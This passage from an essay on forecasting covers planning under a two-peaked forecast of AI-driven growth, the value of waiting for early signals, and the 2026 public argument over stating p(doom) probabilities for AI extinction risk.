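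Planning for the mean is a bad choice if a plan works only in the scenario it was built for. Retraining people for new jobs may suit slow growth, and a new way of sharing income may suit a world where AI does most of the work. A programme designed for the mean of 7.5% growth might fail either way, by retraining people for jobs that are about to vanish if growth is fast, or by sharing out income that hasn't arrived if it is slow.

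A shortage often costs more than an excess. If each point of shortage costs s and each point of excess costs e, the best plan is the s / (s + e) quantile of the forecast. If shortages are three times as costly, that is the 75% quantile, or 14.0% growth. Because of the valley between the two peaks, a small rise in the cost ratio s / e, from 1.44 to 1.56, moves the best plan from 4.6% to 9.1%. Anyone whose ratio is near 1.5 should therefore see both scenarios before accepting a single number.

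Naming the method also helps prevent a headline date from misleading readers. *AI 2027* is named for the year its authors considered most likely when they published it. Their median dates were somewhat later, as Pinker (2026) points out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, so a reader who thought they gave even odds by 2027 would have misunderstood the forecast.

### Keeping both plans open

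The decision-maker may not have to choose yet. Suppose the right plan is worth 100 units and the wrong one is worth nothing. Committing now to the slow world's plan is worth 60 units on average, and committing to the fast world's plan is worth 40. Preparing both and choosing once the scenario is known would be worth 100, so keeping both plans open is worth up to 40 units. A measure worth more than 60 units in each world would also beat committing now.

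Usually the decision-maker will see only an imperfect sign of which scenario is under way. Suppose a sign, such as AI agents running whole companies without staff, would appear by 2032 in 80% of fast worlds and 10% of slow ones. The probability of the fast world rises from 40% to 84% if the sign appears and falls to 13% if it doesn't. Someone who follows the sign will pick the right plan 86% of the time, compared with 60% without it, so waiting is worth up to 26 units.

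A weaker sign may be useless. If it would appear in 50% of fast worlds and 40% of slow ones, seeing it raises the probability of the fast world only to 45%, and the slow plan is still the better choice. A strong sign is also useless if it arrives too late. If a plan takes five years to build and the fast world arrives within a year of the sign, the decision-maker has to start building before the sign appears.

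An organiser can therefore add a short list of signs to the report, giving the chance of each sign in each scenario and the date by which it should appear. *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, an essay by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that identifying the precursors of a catastrophe is more useful to policymakers than the detailed distribution of p(doom) forecasts. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) sees a similar advantage in the AI Risk Outlook's questions about smaller disasters, because people can observe those and perhaps learn something about the larger risk.

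### The 2026 argument over p(doom)

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that questions about p(doom) multiplied after the warning, as did objections to giving such numbers at all.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Gold (2026) argues that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one, whereas epidemiologists forecasting COVID-19 had earlier outbreaks to study. Gold accepts that such numbers can help people compare and revise their beliefs, but would rather people warned the public without a number.

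Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. Averaging can't supply evidence that none of the forecasters had, but the range of their forecasts is still useful. In nearly every group in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasts of extinction by 2100 ran from 0% to about 75%, while the highest group median was 4.75%. A policymaker who saw only the median, or heard only that experts were worried, would not learn how little they agreed.

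Definitions also get lost when people repeat the figures. Shendruk's article restates Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade" as more than 10% by 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, 10% over ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030. Pinker compares Alexander's estimates of extinction, from one in five to one in three, with betting odds on the 2028 Republican nomination. The numbers look alike, but the odds have a deadline and people's money behind them, while Alexander's estimates have no date.

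Harford's objection would hold even if the numbers were accurate. A maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast the demand for computing power, but hardly considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Even a perfect forecast could have left the company with the wrong strategy. This is a good argument against publishing 7.5% by itself, but a much weaker one against publishing two scenarios with a probability for each, because the scenarios would describe what kinds of computers people might want and the probabilities would help the company decide how much to spend preparing for each.

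Defenders of numerical probabilities reply that words are no clearer. The Metaculus essay cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers attached widely different probabilities to the same phrases. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 30% could both call it "a serious possibility", which would hide their disagreement. *In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes that people mean different things by the term, but argues that the question is useful because the answer quickly identifies a disagreement and leads naturally to "why?".

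Numbers also make mistakes easier to catch. In the Metaculus essay's example, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise that estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These answers conflict, because the attack scenario alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. The conflict would not have been visible if the sceptic had answered "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried".

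The critics have a stronger case about how the public interprets probabilities. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, observes that most probabilities people meet, such as rain forecasts and surgical odds, come from a well-understood procedure, so listeners assume an AI researcher's 20% does too. A client whose financial adviser gave a 0.05% chance of ruin would be angry to learn that the adviser had guessed. Valentine has no complete remedy but suggests that speakers clarify the situation.

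For the invented extinction panel, the report might read: "Six of our ten panellists put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, and four put it at 30%. These are personal judgements, not the output of a tested model. Their arithmetic mean is 12%, a figure none of the ten gave."
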